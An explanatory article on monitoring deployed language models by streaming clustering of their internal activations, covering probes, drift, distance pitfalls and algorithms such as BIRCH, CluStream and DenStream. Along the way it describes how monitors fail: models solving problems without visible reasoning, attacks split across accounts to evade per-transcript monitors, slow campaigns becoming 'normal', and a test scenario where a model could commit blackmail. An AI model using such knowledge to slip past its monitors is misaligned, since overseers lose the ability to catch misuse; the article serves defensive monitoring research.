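# Streaming clustering of activations for runtime monitoring of deployed language models

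## What the method would do and the terms it needs

Streaming clustering of activations is a proposed way to monitor a language model while people are using it. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a user's text and produces its own. A streaming clustering algorithm groups similar items as they arrive, and keeps a short summary of each group instead of the items themselves. Applying one to a model's activations would give an operator a continuously updated summary of ordinary traffic, with an alarm when a request fits none of the known groups or when the share of requests in each group changes.

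In an invented example, a company runs a coding assistant, and its monitor holds 500 clusters built from several weeks of ordinary requests. A user asks for a script that renames photos by date. As the model processes the request, the monitor copies one activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, and computes its distance to the centre of each cluster. The nearest centre belongs to a cluster of 20,411 earlier requests, mostly about handling files. The distance is 0.9, below the operator's alarm threshold of 3, so the monitor raises no alarm. It then updates its summary by raising the cluster's count to 20,412 and moving the centre very slightly towards the new activation. If the old centre is c, the old count n and the new activation x, the new centre is c + (x − c)/(n + 1). The monitor can then delete the activation.

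An hour later someone sends a long block of encoded characters and asks the model to decode it and follow the instructions inside. This time the nearest centre is 4.2 away. The monitor raises an alarm, starts a new group with a count of one, and passes the request to a slower, more accurate check by another model or a person. That check may find an attack or a student's puzzle. The distance can't distinguish them because it measures how unusual a request is, not how harmful.

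Interest in internal signals has grown in 2026, partly because text is becoming a poorer record of what models do. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, one of the institute's tests showed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. Earlier models had reached problems that would take about 6 minutes.

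### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer uses a token's vector and those of the tokens before it to compute an adjustment, which it adds to the token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total for the latest token into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

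An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. A 500-token reply from a 32-layer model produces 16,000 of them, so the operator has to choose which to read. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a software library that copies activations out of a model as it serves users, and describes the residual stream as the standard place to look. The library lets the operator specify a layer and a position, such as the last token of the prompt or every second token of the reply. Reading at the end of the prompt leaves time to stop the reply before it starts, but the operator has to wait until the end of the reply to also cover what the model did with the request.

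Clustering is useful only if requests that differ in ways an operator cares about fall into different clusters. Khatri cites work in which simple classifiers recovered properties such as deception from activations, but those classifiers were trained with labels for those properties. A clustering algorithm uses only the distances between activations, which may reflect trivial differences between requests.

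In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied models trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and by a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. They fitted anomaly detectors on Alice prompts alone, so a detector could succeed just by reacting to an unfamiliar name. To address this, they introduced 16 names of each type and tested on names the detector had not met. A detector based on distance from the average activation then performed worse, or no better, on every dataset but one.

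### Streams, drift and the words for errors

The activations that the operator reads form a data stream, a sequence of items that the monitor processes once, in order, and cannot store in full. Streaming clustering is designed for such data, as *Online Density-Based Clustering for Real-Time Narrative Evolution Monitoring* (2026) explains in a survey of the main algorithms. Several of these algorithms keep micro-clusters, which are small groups of nearby items stored only as summary statistics. These are usually a count, a sum and a sum of squares, which are enough to compute the group's centre and spread. The monitor's reference set consists of the summaries it treats as normal.

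Drift is a change over time in the distribution that produces the stream. Attackers can cause it, but so can a new product feature or a launch in another country. Benign novelty is harmless traffic that is new to the monitor. It is the main problem for any alarm that reacts to newness.

Four numbers describe how well an alarm works. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive, 50 of them harmful, and the monitor raises 59 alarms, 40 of them on harmful requests. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is 5%. Recall, the share of harmful requests that raise an alarm, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that raise an alarm, is 19 out of 950, or 2%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 40 out of 59, or about 68%, and it drops quickly as harmful requests become rarer.

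These figures also depend on what counts as one item and who labelled it harmless. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a monitor that learns from labelled examples and scores stretches of a conversation. At one threshold, it flagged 0.80% of the stretches in wholly harmless conversations, but 21.0% of the stretches labelled harmless inside harmful conversations. When the researchers read the flagged stretches in the harmful conversations, many appeared to contain harmful content, so some of the apparent false alarms were probably labelling errors.

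### Clustering compared with activation probes

The established way to monitor activations is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one named behaviour. To build a probe for malware requests, an engineer collects malware requests and harmless ones, runs both through the model, and fits a rule that separates the two sets of activations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise exchanges that might lead to significant harm, and the probes also worked well on real data of other kinds. Google already uses probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini.

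A clusterer needs only normal traffic, and nobody has to describe the harm in advance, so in principle it can flag kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. This matters because labels go out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and the detector got worse over the next nine months as the attacks changed.

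The most direct comparison of detection accuracy with and without labels comes from Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They took activations from six open models, using a pool of about 206,000 safe examples for each. They converted the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features, and grouped the results with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. A new item's score was its distance from the nearest centre, counted over the most commonly active features. At a 5% false positive rate, this method caught between 26% and 68% of harmful items, depending on the model, while a probe trained on labelled harmful examples caught between 88% and 96%.

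That comparison favours the probe, because it had labels for the harms tested. A second result is a more serious problem for the clusterer. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that the reference set did not contain and measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect score is 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The clusterer's AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six models. It was below 0.5 on three of them, which means that harmless items tended to be scored as more suspicious than harmful ones. Adjusting the scores cluster by cluster raised the AUROC above 0.96 on every model, but the adjustment used labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, so the method was no longer label-free.

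*Watch the Weights* (2025) raises another objection, that clustering methods need a sizable proportion of anomalous examples to form a meaningful cluster, and anomalies are rare in real monitoring. This is a serious problem for a monitor that relies on harmful requests forming their own cluster. It is less of a problem for a monitor that measures distance from normal traffic, which can flag the first anomaly. But if some harmful use was already common in the traffic used to build the reference set, this second kind of monitor will treat it as normal.

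### What a clusterer might catch

The simplest target is a single odd request, like the encoded block in the example above. To detect one, the monitor needs only a distance and a threshold, but existing results are mixed. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all their models and tasks. On one of their two models, Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROC was below 0.8 on every dataset outside arithmetic, and often close to chance. *TrajGuard* (2026), a system that follows a model's internal states during a reply to catch jailbreaks, requires evidence of malicious meaning, not just statistical deviation, before cutting off a reply. This suggests that a clusterer should send odd requests to review rather than block them.

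Detecting a new group of recurring requests can require memory across users. An attacker can divide a job into pieces and spread them over many accounts, so that no single conversation looks alarming. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) presents attacks of this kind that evaded standard monitors, which score one transcript at a time. Its proposed monitor clusters related conversations from different accounts. When a cluster reaches a critical threshold, a language model reads the conversations together and judges whether they belong to a misuse campaign. A method that clusters activations could look for the same pattern by watching for new clusters that grow quickly, provided that the activations from the pieces lie near one another and away from older clusters.

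The mix of traffic may shift slowly while every request still looks familiar. Security questions might go from 2% to 6% of requests over a month without any individual distance growing. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar case on benchmark data, with language models that choose from a fixed list of answers. One test counted the model's answers in each window of 50 items and compared the counts with the usual ones. It detected 95–99% of the shifts in answer frequencies that detectors based on the model's confidence or internal states had missed. Counting requests per cluster could detect shifts in traffic in the same way, though the experiment did not include clusters.

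### Changes in the users and changes in the model

Activations depend on the model as well as the request, so they change when the company updates the model, even if users send the same requests. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect on probes by running the same prompts through public models before and after an update, without changing the probe or its threshold. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a check on ranking would have missed the problem. A clusterer is probably at least as vulnerable, since its centres are positions in the old model's activation space.

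To tell whether the model or the traffic has changed, the operator can keep a fixed set of harmless prompts and run it through the model again after each update. If the activations from those prompts have moved, the model has changed. If only the activations from live traffic have moved, the traffic has changed. Shire and Kim used stored prompts in a similar way to reset the probe's threshold, which brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine cases in the first phase of their study. A general test for any shift in the scores was less useful, because it caught most of the damaging updates but also raised an alarm on about half of the harmless ones.

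Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points to further sources of drift, including the search system that feeds documents to the model, the tools it calls and its refusal policy. Xie would build monitoring first on the observable record of prompts, responses and feedback, and treat internal signals as an optional refinement because they are specific to one model and often inaccessible. A company that serves its own model can access these signals, but it still has to rebuild or re-check its clusters whenever the model changes.

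### The state of direct evidence

As of December 2026, no published system is known to run an incremental clusterer over the activations of a deployed language model. The evidence comes from work on parts of the method, and even the most similar work lacks at least one part. Chen and colleagues cluster activations, but they fit the clusters once, on stored data. Saeed and colleagues combine change detectors with distances between internal states, but they use benchmark streams and no clusters. *TrajGuard* treats activations as a stream, but only token by token within a single reply. *RangeAD* (2026) records a normal interval for each neuron and has results for tables, images and time series, but it leaves language models to future work.

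Most systems that learn from a stream or already run at scale use inputs other than activations. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) clusters key phrases that a language model extracts from text. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) maintains a changing set of normal patterns for time series. The largest deployed example, *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026), covers a service with hundreds of millions of users, using structured descriptions in place of the private conversations.

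The untested step is therefore to keep updating the reference set of activations as live traffic comes in. This might fix the weakness that Chen and colleagues found, because the monitor could come to treat a new but harmless kind of request as normal after seeing enough of it. But it could also come to treat a patient attacker's requests as normal in the same way.

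## From activations to a data stream

The monitor in the coding example copied one activation per request and measured its distance from each cluster centre. To build it, the operator had to choose a layer, a token and a way of combining several activations into one item, and had to assume that the distance between two items is meaningful. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from probes. Engineers can train probes on several layers and keep the one that best matches their labels, but operators who cluster activations have no labels to help them detect a bad choice.

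### Which layer

In the lowest layers, an activation mostly encodes its own token, because the model has mixed in little of the surrounding text yet. In the highest layers, it mostly encodes the model's prediction of the next word. Engineers therefore tend to read activations from the middle layers, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes the work behind Google's misuse probes.

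A monitor that reads only one layer can miss a lot. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, built small logical rules from sparse-autoencoder features and tested them on 24 classification tasks with the model Gemma-2-9B. When they limited the rules to layer 20 and the last token, accuracy was 7.64 percentage points below a full probe on the same kind of features. Reading all layers and tokens closed most of the gap. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in one model, and found that the best layer depended on the behaviour and the data. An operator therefore can't tune the choice of layer for harms that aren't yet known.

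Clusters can also represent different things at different layers. On multiple-choice questions, researchers have seen activations group by subject in early layers and, in fine-tuned models, by answer in the second half of the layers. Subtracting one layer's activation from the next layer's leaves only what the later layer added and discards what was already in the residual stream.

### Which tokens

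The last token of the prompt is the only prompt token that can draw on the whole prompt. In a chat product, it is usually the same formatting marker for every user, so differences between activations don't come from the token itself. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that processes images and text, found that a classifier reading layer 0 at this token was at chance, with an accuracy of 0.250. At the first token of the answer, accuracy rose to 0.661 because that token already contained the model's answer.

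Reading activations at every generated token covers the whole reply, but the 500 items from a 500-token reply are not independent observations. Many of the clusters may reflect grammar or punctuation, and some tokens may belong to no cluster. *transformers resist their own architecture*, a LessWrong post, applied a density-based algorithm (one that leaves isolated points unassigned) to activations from GPT-2 Large, and tokens fell into clusters only about half the time. GPT-2 is old and small, but if larger models are similar, a per-token alarm for "fits no cluster" would go off too often to be useful.

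Averaging activations over the reply gives one item per request but dilutes any signal that appears in only a few tokens. If 10 tokens out of 500 each move 50 units away from normal in the same direction, the average moves by 1 unit. Formatting tokens dilute the signal further, so Bajwa and Poesio removed them from one of their training sets, where they made up 53% of the tokens.

Kramár and colleagues met the same problem in long prompts that contained a small amount of harmful text. One of their solutions averages scores within windows of 10 tokens and keeps the highest average. A clusterer could do the same with distances, but longer texts have more windows and so more chances of a false alarm. If a harmless window has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, and windows are independent and don't overlap, a 500-token text raises a false alarm 0.05% of the time and a 50,000-token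 text about 5% of the time. The operator would need a threshold that rises with the length of the text.

No method of combining tokens is best for every task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looked for environmental, social and governance content, the last token worked best for the environmental task, and taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens worked best for the other two. A clusterer that uses this maximum groups vectors that may not resemble the activation of any actual token.

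The reference set and the live traffic have to use the same token positions, whichever the operator picks. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then scored every token and kept the maximum. This was worse than reading only the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC. The loss came from applying a last-token direction to other tokens, where the activations can have different averages and spreads. Cluster centres built from last-token activations would probably fit other tokens poorly for the same reason.

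One vector per session dilutes a single bad request among many good ones, and if that vector is an average, it also loses the order of the requests. An agent that reads a password file and then opens a network connection would have the same session average as one that does the reverse, if the activations were the same. But one vector per request can miss a job that looks harmful only as a whole.

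### Why raw distances mislead

A few coordinates can be thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. These massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Setting just four of them to zero wrecked the model's performance, but replacing them with their average values left it unchanged, so they carry almost no information about the text.

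This matters most for averages. Across 100 texts, the largest coordinate had a mean of about 2,557. The first token alone adds about 51 to the average for that coordinate in a 50-token prompt, but only about 5 in a 500-token prompt. Even if these two prompts were on the same subject, their difference in length would put them about 46 units apart. If the other coordinates have a standard deviation of around 0.5, which is typical of the values Sun and colleagues report, two random activations would differ by only about 45 units across all those coordinates combined, so clustering would group prompts largely by length. Skipping the first token helps in some models, but in Mixtral-8x7B massive activations also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

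They can also cause numerical overflow. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), values in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format. Micro-clusters store sums of squares, which can exceed this limit even when the activations are much smaller. For example, the square of 2,622 is almost 6.9 million.

Some newer models still have massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as pervasive and traces their appearance to a single channel whose position is fixed in each model. Some designs add a gate that scales the output of the attention step, in which the model combines information from different tokens. In a small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate cut the average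 largest value from 74.9 to 36.2, and it cites an earlier experiment in which the value fell from 1,053 to 125. The type of gate matters. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a static gate, which does not respond to the input, failed to suppress massive activations, so an operator has to check each model for them.

Activations also share a common direction, so unrelated requests can look alike when compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), random pairs of texts had an average similarity of 0.47 in Mistral-7B and 0.57 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 0.02 in some small models trained to compare sentences.

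The coordinates that dominate distances between activations may not be the ones that matter most to the model. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four small models and found that one to five coordinates dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. These coordinates correlated strongly with token position and punctuation, but removing some other coordinates changed the models' predictions more.

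### Distances in high dimension

Even if every coordinate had the same scale, high dimensionality would cause another problem, because distances between random activations would vary little relative to their average. Suppose an activation has d independent coordinates, each normally distributed with variance 1. The difference between two random activations has variance 2 in each coordinate, so the squared distance has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). The distance itself is then about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about √(8d) / (2√(2d)) = 1, whatever the number of coordinates. The distance is about 8 ± 1 at d = 32 and 90.5 ± 1 at d = 4,096.

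Suppose one activation differs from the other by an extra 10 units in a single coordinate, which adds about 100 to the squared distance. At d = 32, the distance rises from 8 to 12.8, far outside the normal range. At d = 4,096, it rises from 90.5 to 91.1, still within the normal range.

In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a general version. If the spread of distances shrinks relative to their average as the number of dimensions increases, the nearest point ends up almost as far away as the farthest. They also described an exception. When data falls into tight clusters and a new point lands inside one, that cluster is clearly the nearest, and the others are all about equally far away. An ordinary request can therefore have a meaningful nearest cluster, but the nearest cluster to a request that fits nowhere may be close to arbitrary. Reviewers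 shouldn't rely much on the cluster's label in that case.

The example overstates the effect for real activations, because their coordinates are correlated. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, showed that distances can stay well spread in any number of dimensions if shared underlying factors contribute enough to the coordinates. Parupudi's measurements suggest that Mistral-7B's activations effectively use only about 16 of their 4,096 dimensions. For normally distributed data, this would give distances a spread of about 18% of their average, compared with 1.1% in the example with independent coordinates. But it also means that about 16 directions largely determine the distance, so an anomaly in any other direction barely changes it.

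### Correcting and compressing the vectors

Centring subtracts the average activation from each item. This removes the shared direction from cosine similarity but leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, because every point moves by the same amount. Scaling divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that a massive coordinate counts no more than any other. Timkey and van Schijndel found that doing both brought similarity scores closer to human judgements of word similarity. Removing the correlations between coordinates as well makes the data more like the independent example, and the distances bunch together again. A streaming monitor has to keep its scaling fixed or convert every stored centre each time the scaling changes.

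Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data varies most. Keeping the first 32 would reduce 4,096 numbers to 32 and make distances more sensitive to changes in those directions, but rare behaviour may lie in the discarded ones. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and lies 10 standard deviations from normal in some direction. Such requests add only about 1% to the variance in that direction, because 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01. PCA would rank the direction almost exactly as if the harmful requests didn't exist, and could easily discard it.

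Variance is a questionable guide to importance. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) points out that an engineer can rescale a direction inside a network and adjust the later layers to match without changing the network's behaviour. Parupudi did the opposite of PCA, removing the ten directions with the most variance. In nine models whose variance was concentrated in few directions, the correlation between cosine similarity and the reference labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. In ten models with more evenly spread variance, it fell by 0.014 because their top directions held useful information.

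Sparse-autoencoder features, which Chen and colleagues used in their clusterer, are another option. People can often interpret them, which would help a reviewer see why a request looked odd. But each layer needs its own encoder, and Spanioli and David note that probes on these features do not consistently beat probes on raw activations. Their system saves memory by computing only the features a rule needs, but it uses labels to choose them. A clusterer looking for unknown harms has no such labels, so it cannot choose features this way. It would also miss any kind of behaviour for which the autoencoder had learned no feature.

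Even a well-scaled distance between activations may be a poor measure of how differently the model will act. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) gradually changed one activation into another after the first layer and tracked the output. The output hardly changed within some regions, but a small step at their boundaries could change it significantly.

### What the clusters would be about

Even if the operator gets the distances right, the clusters will follow whatever differs most between requests. This can be informative in a model with a single task. *How are activations in a transformer clustered together*, another LessWrong post, examined a small model trained to add four-digit numbers and found that nearby activations corresponded to steps such as selecting a digit or handling a carry. A deployed assistant, however, handles far more varied text.

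Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that clustering can easily follow the wrong feature. They wanted to sort movie reviews into positive and negative using activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, k-means with two clusters sorted the reviews by the added word, and its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, and the clusters followed that opinion instead of the review. A monitor with 500 clusters could in principle separate both features, but it would still tend to divide traffic by the most prominent ones.

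One response is to remove the prominent feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) does this by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. To avoid erasing the target feature as well, the method relies on pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer given, which live traffic does not contain.

Labels help, but they may not be enough to predict what a model is about to do. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (2026), Fomin, David and LeVi asked whether an internal signal could warn of a harmful action before the model generated it, rather than only describe the circumstances. They reported negative results from three model families.

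They prefilled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's reply with an unsafe opening and read the activation at the opening's last token. That activation identified the prompt's domain almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Their best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUROC of only 0.801, and its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained on one domain and tested on another, there was no gain in five of the six combinations.

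With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original model (AUC 1.000) failed as a warning signal. It never crossed its threshold, either in the 143 contexts checked just before the assistant's turn or in the 342 cases in which the model went on to continue an unsafe reply.

The third test used emotion directions in Gemma-3-27B-IT, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. The directions were meaningful, but two versions of the scenario produced indistinguishable internal states until their text first differed. Fomin and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour by adding the emotion directions to its activations. The effects looked less specific to emotion once they compared them with the effects of adding directions for unrelated subjects, including cats and the weather.

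These results are more worrying for a clusterer than for a probe. The Llama probe learned from examples of the behaviour, while a clusterer would find the behaviour only if it were among the larger differences between activations. Clusters are much more likely to form around the domain of the prompt. This is less of a problem for detecting misuse by users, because a request for malware appears in the prompt, but it is a serious problem for detecting misbehaviour by the model, where a harmless run and a harmful one can begin with the same text. As long as the text is identical, the activations are too, and no monitor can use them to tell the runs apart.

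An operator looking for misbehaviour should therefore also read activations while the model is acting, and compare each run with others in the same situation. For example, the monitor could compare an agent that is deleting files with a reference set of ordinary file deletions. Nobody is known to have tested this with a streaming clusterer, but a simple trial would use pairs of runs on the same task, with one run in each pair ending in a harmful action. If the harmful run moves no further from normal than a harmless run whose subject changes from sport to the weather, the monitor is responding to the subject.

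## How incremental clustering summarises a stream

The monitor turns each request into a vector and has to summarise millions of these vectors without storing them. Most streaming algorithms do this with the same few running totals. They differ in when they start a new cluster, when they merge or delete an old one, and how quickly they reduce the weight of old data. These choices determine how long an unusual request continues to look unusual.

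### Three running totals

*BIRCH* (Zhang, Ramakrishnan and Livny, 1996) introduced a method for clustering large databases that describes each group of points by three totals: the number of points N, their sum LS, and the sum of their squares SS. The group's centre is c = LS/N. Its radius is the root-mean-square distance from the points to the centre, which an algorithm can compute from these totals without the points themselves.

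For one point x, the squared distance to the centre is |x|² − 2c·x + |c|². Adding this up over all N points gives SS − 2c·LS + N|c|². Since LS = Nc, the total simplifies to SS − N|c|². Dividing by N and taking the square root gives the radius:

R = √(SS/N − |LS/N|²)

The points (1,1), (2,1), (1,2) and (2,2) give N = 4 and LS = (6,6). Their squares add up to 10 in each coordinate, so SS = (10,10), or 20 in total. BIRCH keeps only the total, while later algorithms keep one sum per coordinate, which also shows how far the group spreads along each coordinate. The centre is (1.5,1.5) and the radius is √(20/4 − 4.5) = √0.5, or about 0.707.

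To add a fifth point, the algorithm adds 1 to N, the point to LS and the squares of its coordinates to SS. To merge two groups, it adds their totals. An operator who saved the totals at the end of last week can also subtract them from today's to get the totals for this week alone.

The summary loses the shape of the group. If half the points are at −1 and half at +1, the totals are the same as for an equal number of points spread evenly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A new point at 0 would look normal, although no point has appeared there before. This is one reason to keep many small groups instead of a few large ones.

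Rounding can also make the subtraction in the radius formula inaccurate. Suppose one of the massive coordinates described earlier averages 2,622 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Near the square of that average, neighbouring values in the common 32-bit number format are 0.5 apart, so the variance of 0.25 is lost. Subtracting a fixed reference vector from each activation before adding the result to the totals avoids this by keeping the numbers small.

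### From fixed centres to a tree

Online k-means needs only N and LS. It keeps a fixed number of centres, k, which often start at the first k points. For each later point, it moves the nearest centre slightly towards that point, as in the photo-renaming example.

The algorithm has no rule for starting a new group, so every point joins an existing one, however far away it is. A monitor needs a separate distance threshold and should skip the update for points beyond it. The step also shrinks as a centre gains members. A centre with 20,411 members moves only 1/20,412 of the way towards a new point, so it hardly follows drift. A constant step of 1/100 would follow drift, but the latest 300 points would then have about 95% of the influence on the centre.

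The result also depends on the order of arrival. Suppose k = 2 and the points are 0, 1, 10 and 11. If they arrive as 0, 10, 1, 11, the groups are {0, 1} and {10, 11}. If they arrive as 0, 1, 10, 11, the starting centres are 0 and 1. Both later points then join the second centre, so the groups are {0} and {1, 10, 11}.

BIRCH lets the number of groups vary. Each new point enters at the top of a tree and follows the closest branch at each level until it reaches a leaf, which holds a limited number of groups. If the closest group can take in the point and stay below a size limit T, the point joins it. Otherwise the point starts its own group, and if the leaf has no room for it, the leaf splits in two. When the tree outgrows the available memory, BIRCH raises T and builds a smaller tree from the existing groups, without rereading the data. It can also set aside groups with less than a quarter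 of the average number of points as possible outliers, and try later to fit them back in.

Zhang and colleagues tested BIRCH on 100,000 two-dimensional points in 100 clusters, with memory equal to about 5% of the data. Clustering took less than 50 seconds on a workstation of the time. In one dataset, where the clusters had a radius of 1.41, BIRCH found centres that were on average 0.07 from the true ones. Feeding in the clusters one at a time instead of shuffling the points made almost no difference.

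That last result is less reassuring for a monitor that has deleted its activations. In the tests, BIRCH regrouped all the leaf entries together at the end, then made another pass over the data to reassign every point. The monitor can do the regrouping but not the extra pass. Without that pass, as Zhang and colleagues point out, two copies of the same point that arrive at different times can end up in different groups.

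### Adding time to the summary

BIRCH's totals cover everything since the start, so a year of old traffic can hide a change in the past week. *A Framework for Clustering Evolving Data Streams* (Aggarwal, Han and colleagues, 2003) presents CluStream, which is designed to deal with this. For each micro-cluster, CluStream also stores the sum and the sum of squares of the points' arrival times. Each micro-cluster therefore takes 2d + 3 numbers for data with d coordinates, or 8,195 for an activation of 4,096 numbers.

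CluStream begins by running ordinary k-means on a first batch of points, 2,000 in the experiments, to create a fixed number of micro-clusters. It then handles each new point in three steps:

1. It finds the micro-cluster with the nearest centre.
2. If the point lies within t times that micro-cluster's radius, CluStream adds it to the totals. A micro-cluster with only one point has no radius, so the limit is its distance to the nearest other micro-cluster.
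3. If the point lies outside the limit, it starts a new micro-cluster. To make room, CluStream deletes one whose latest points are too old or, if all are still active, merges the two closest.

The experiments used t = 2, which left 1.62% of the points in a network-traffic dataset and 0.12% in a dataset of charity donors outside the limit. The figures were 14.85% and 11.18% at t = 1, and 0.176% and 0.0074% at t = 4. For a service with a million requests a day, even a rate of 1.62% would mean 16,200 new micro-clusters a day, enough to fill a monitor with room for 500 micro-clusters 32 times.

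CluStream also saves snapshots of all its micro-clusters, spaced closely for recent times and further apart for older ones. After 55 time steps, one version holds snapshots from times 16, 24, 32, 36, 40, 44, 46, 48 and 50 to 55. A stream that ran for 100 years with one time step per second would need about 95 snapshots. However far back an analyst wanted to look, one snapshot would be at least that old but less than twice as old.

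Subtracting an old snapshot from the current totals summarises the requests that arrived in between. Suppose a cluster had 20,000 requests last Monday and has 20,412 today, and the 412 new requests are centred 1 unit away from the old centre. The overall centre has moved by only about 0.02, but subtraction recovers the full shift of 1. The operator still needs a change detector to decide whether such a shift is more than chance.

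For an overview, an offline step runs k-means on the micro-cluster centres, giving more weight to those with more points. It can also list the micro-clusters that appeared or disappeared between two dates. In a quiet period of the network data, eight connections formed three new micro-clusters. All eight were normal traffic with some odd feature, such as an unusual number of bytes sent. Later, a flooding attack completely replaced the normal traffic, and 198 of its 200 connections fell into two new micro-clusters. Such an attack is much easier to detect than a few harmful requests among a million ordinary ones.

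### Forgetting old traffic and promoting outliers

CluStream uses the same kind of micro-cluster for a single outlier as for a group of 20,000 points. DenStream, which Cao, Ester and colleagues (2006) introduced in *Density-Based Clustering over an Evolving Data Stream with Noise*, distinguishes the two by weight. Each point has a weight of 2^(−λt), where t is the time since the point arrived and λ sets the speed of forgetting, so the weight halves every 1/λ units of time. A group's weight is the sum of its points' weights. Because these all shrink at the same rate, the algorithm can apply the decay to a whole group by multiplying its totals by one number.

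DenStream keeps potential micro-clusters, which have enough weight to count as part of the normal pattern, and outlier micro-clusters, which do not. It adds a new point to the nearest potential micro-cluster if the micro-cluster's radius would stay within a limit ε. Otherwise, it applies the same test to the nearest outlier micro-cluster, and if that fails too, it starts a new outlier micro-cluster from the point. An outlier micro-cluster that gains enough weight becomes a potential one. The offline step then joins neighbouring potential micro-clusters into larger clusters of any shape.

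The four points from the earlier example illustrate promotion. Suppose the monitor uses CluStream's boundary of twice the radius, ignores decay, and promotes a new group to normal when it has four members. The original group has centre (1.5,1.5) and boundary 1.414. The point (2,2.5) is 1.118 from the centre, so the group absorbs it. The totals become N = 5, LS = (8,8.5) and SS = (14,16.25), the centre moves to (1.6,1.7), and the radius grows to 0.775.

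The next point, (6,6), lies 6.15 from the centre, far outside the new boundary of 1.549, so it starts its own micro-cluster and raises an alarm. Then (7,7), (6,7) and (7,6) arrive. Each falls within the second micro-cluster's boundary, and the last brings its count to four. The monitor promotes the micro-cluster, and a fifth request at (6.5,6.5) raises no alarm.

Promotion is the most important event for a safety monitor to report, although most users of clustering would count it as a success because the algorithm has learned a new pattern without help. It means that a kind of request that recently looked strange now arrives regularly, and that the monitor is about to stop flagging it. These requests might come from a new product feature or a misuse campaign, and N, LS and SS cannot be used to tell which. The monitor should therefore not promote the group until someone has approved it. It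 should also store the identifiers of a few member requests, because a reviewer cannot turn a sum of activations back into text.

The order of arrival can also prevent promotion. If the same three points arrive in the order (6,7), (7,6), (7,7), the first joins (6,6) to form a group with centre (6,6.5) and a boundary of 1. The point (7,6) is 1.118 away from that centre, so it starts a separate group, which (7,7) then joins. The monitor now has two groups of two, and neither reaches the threshold. DenStream's fixed limit on the radius, if set to 1, would have kept all four points together.

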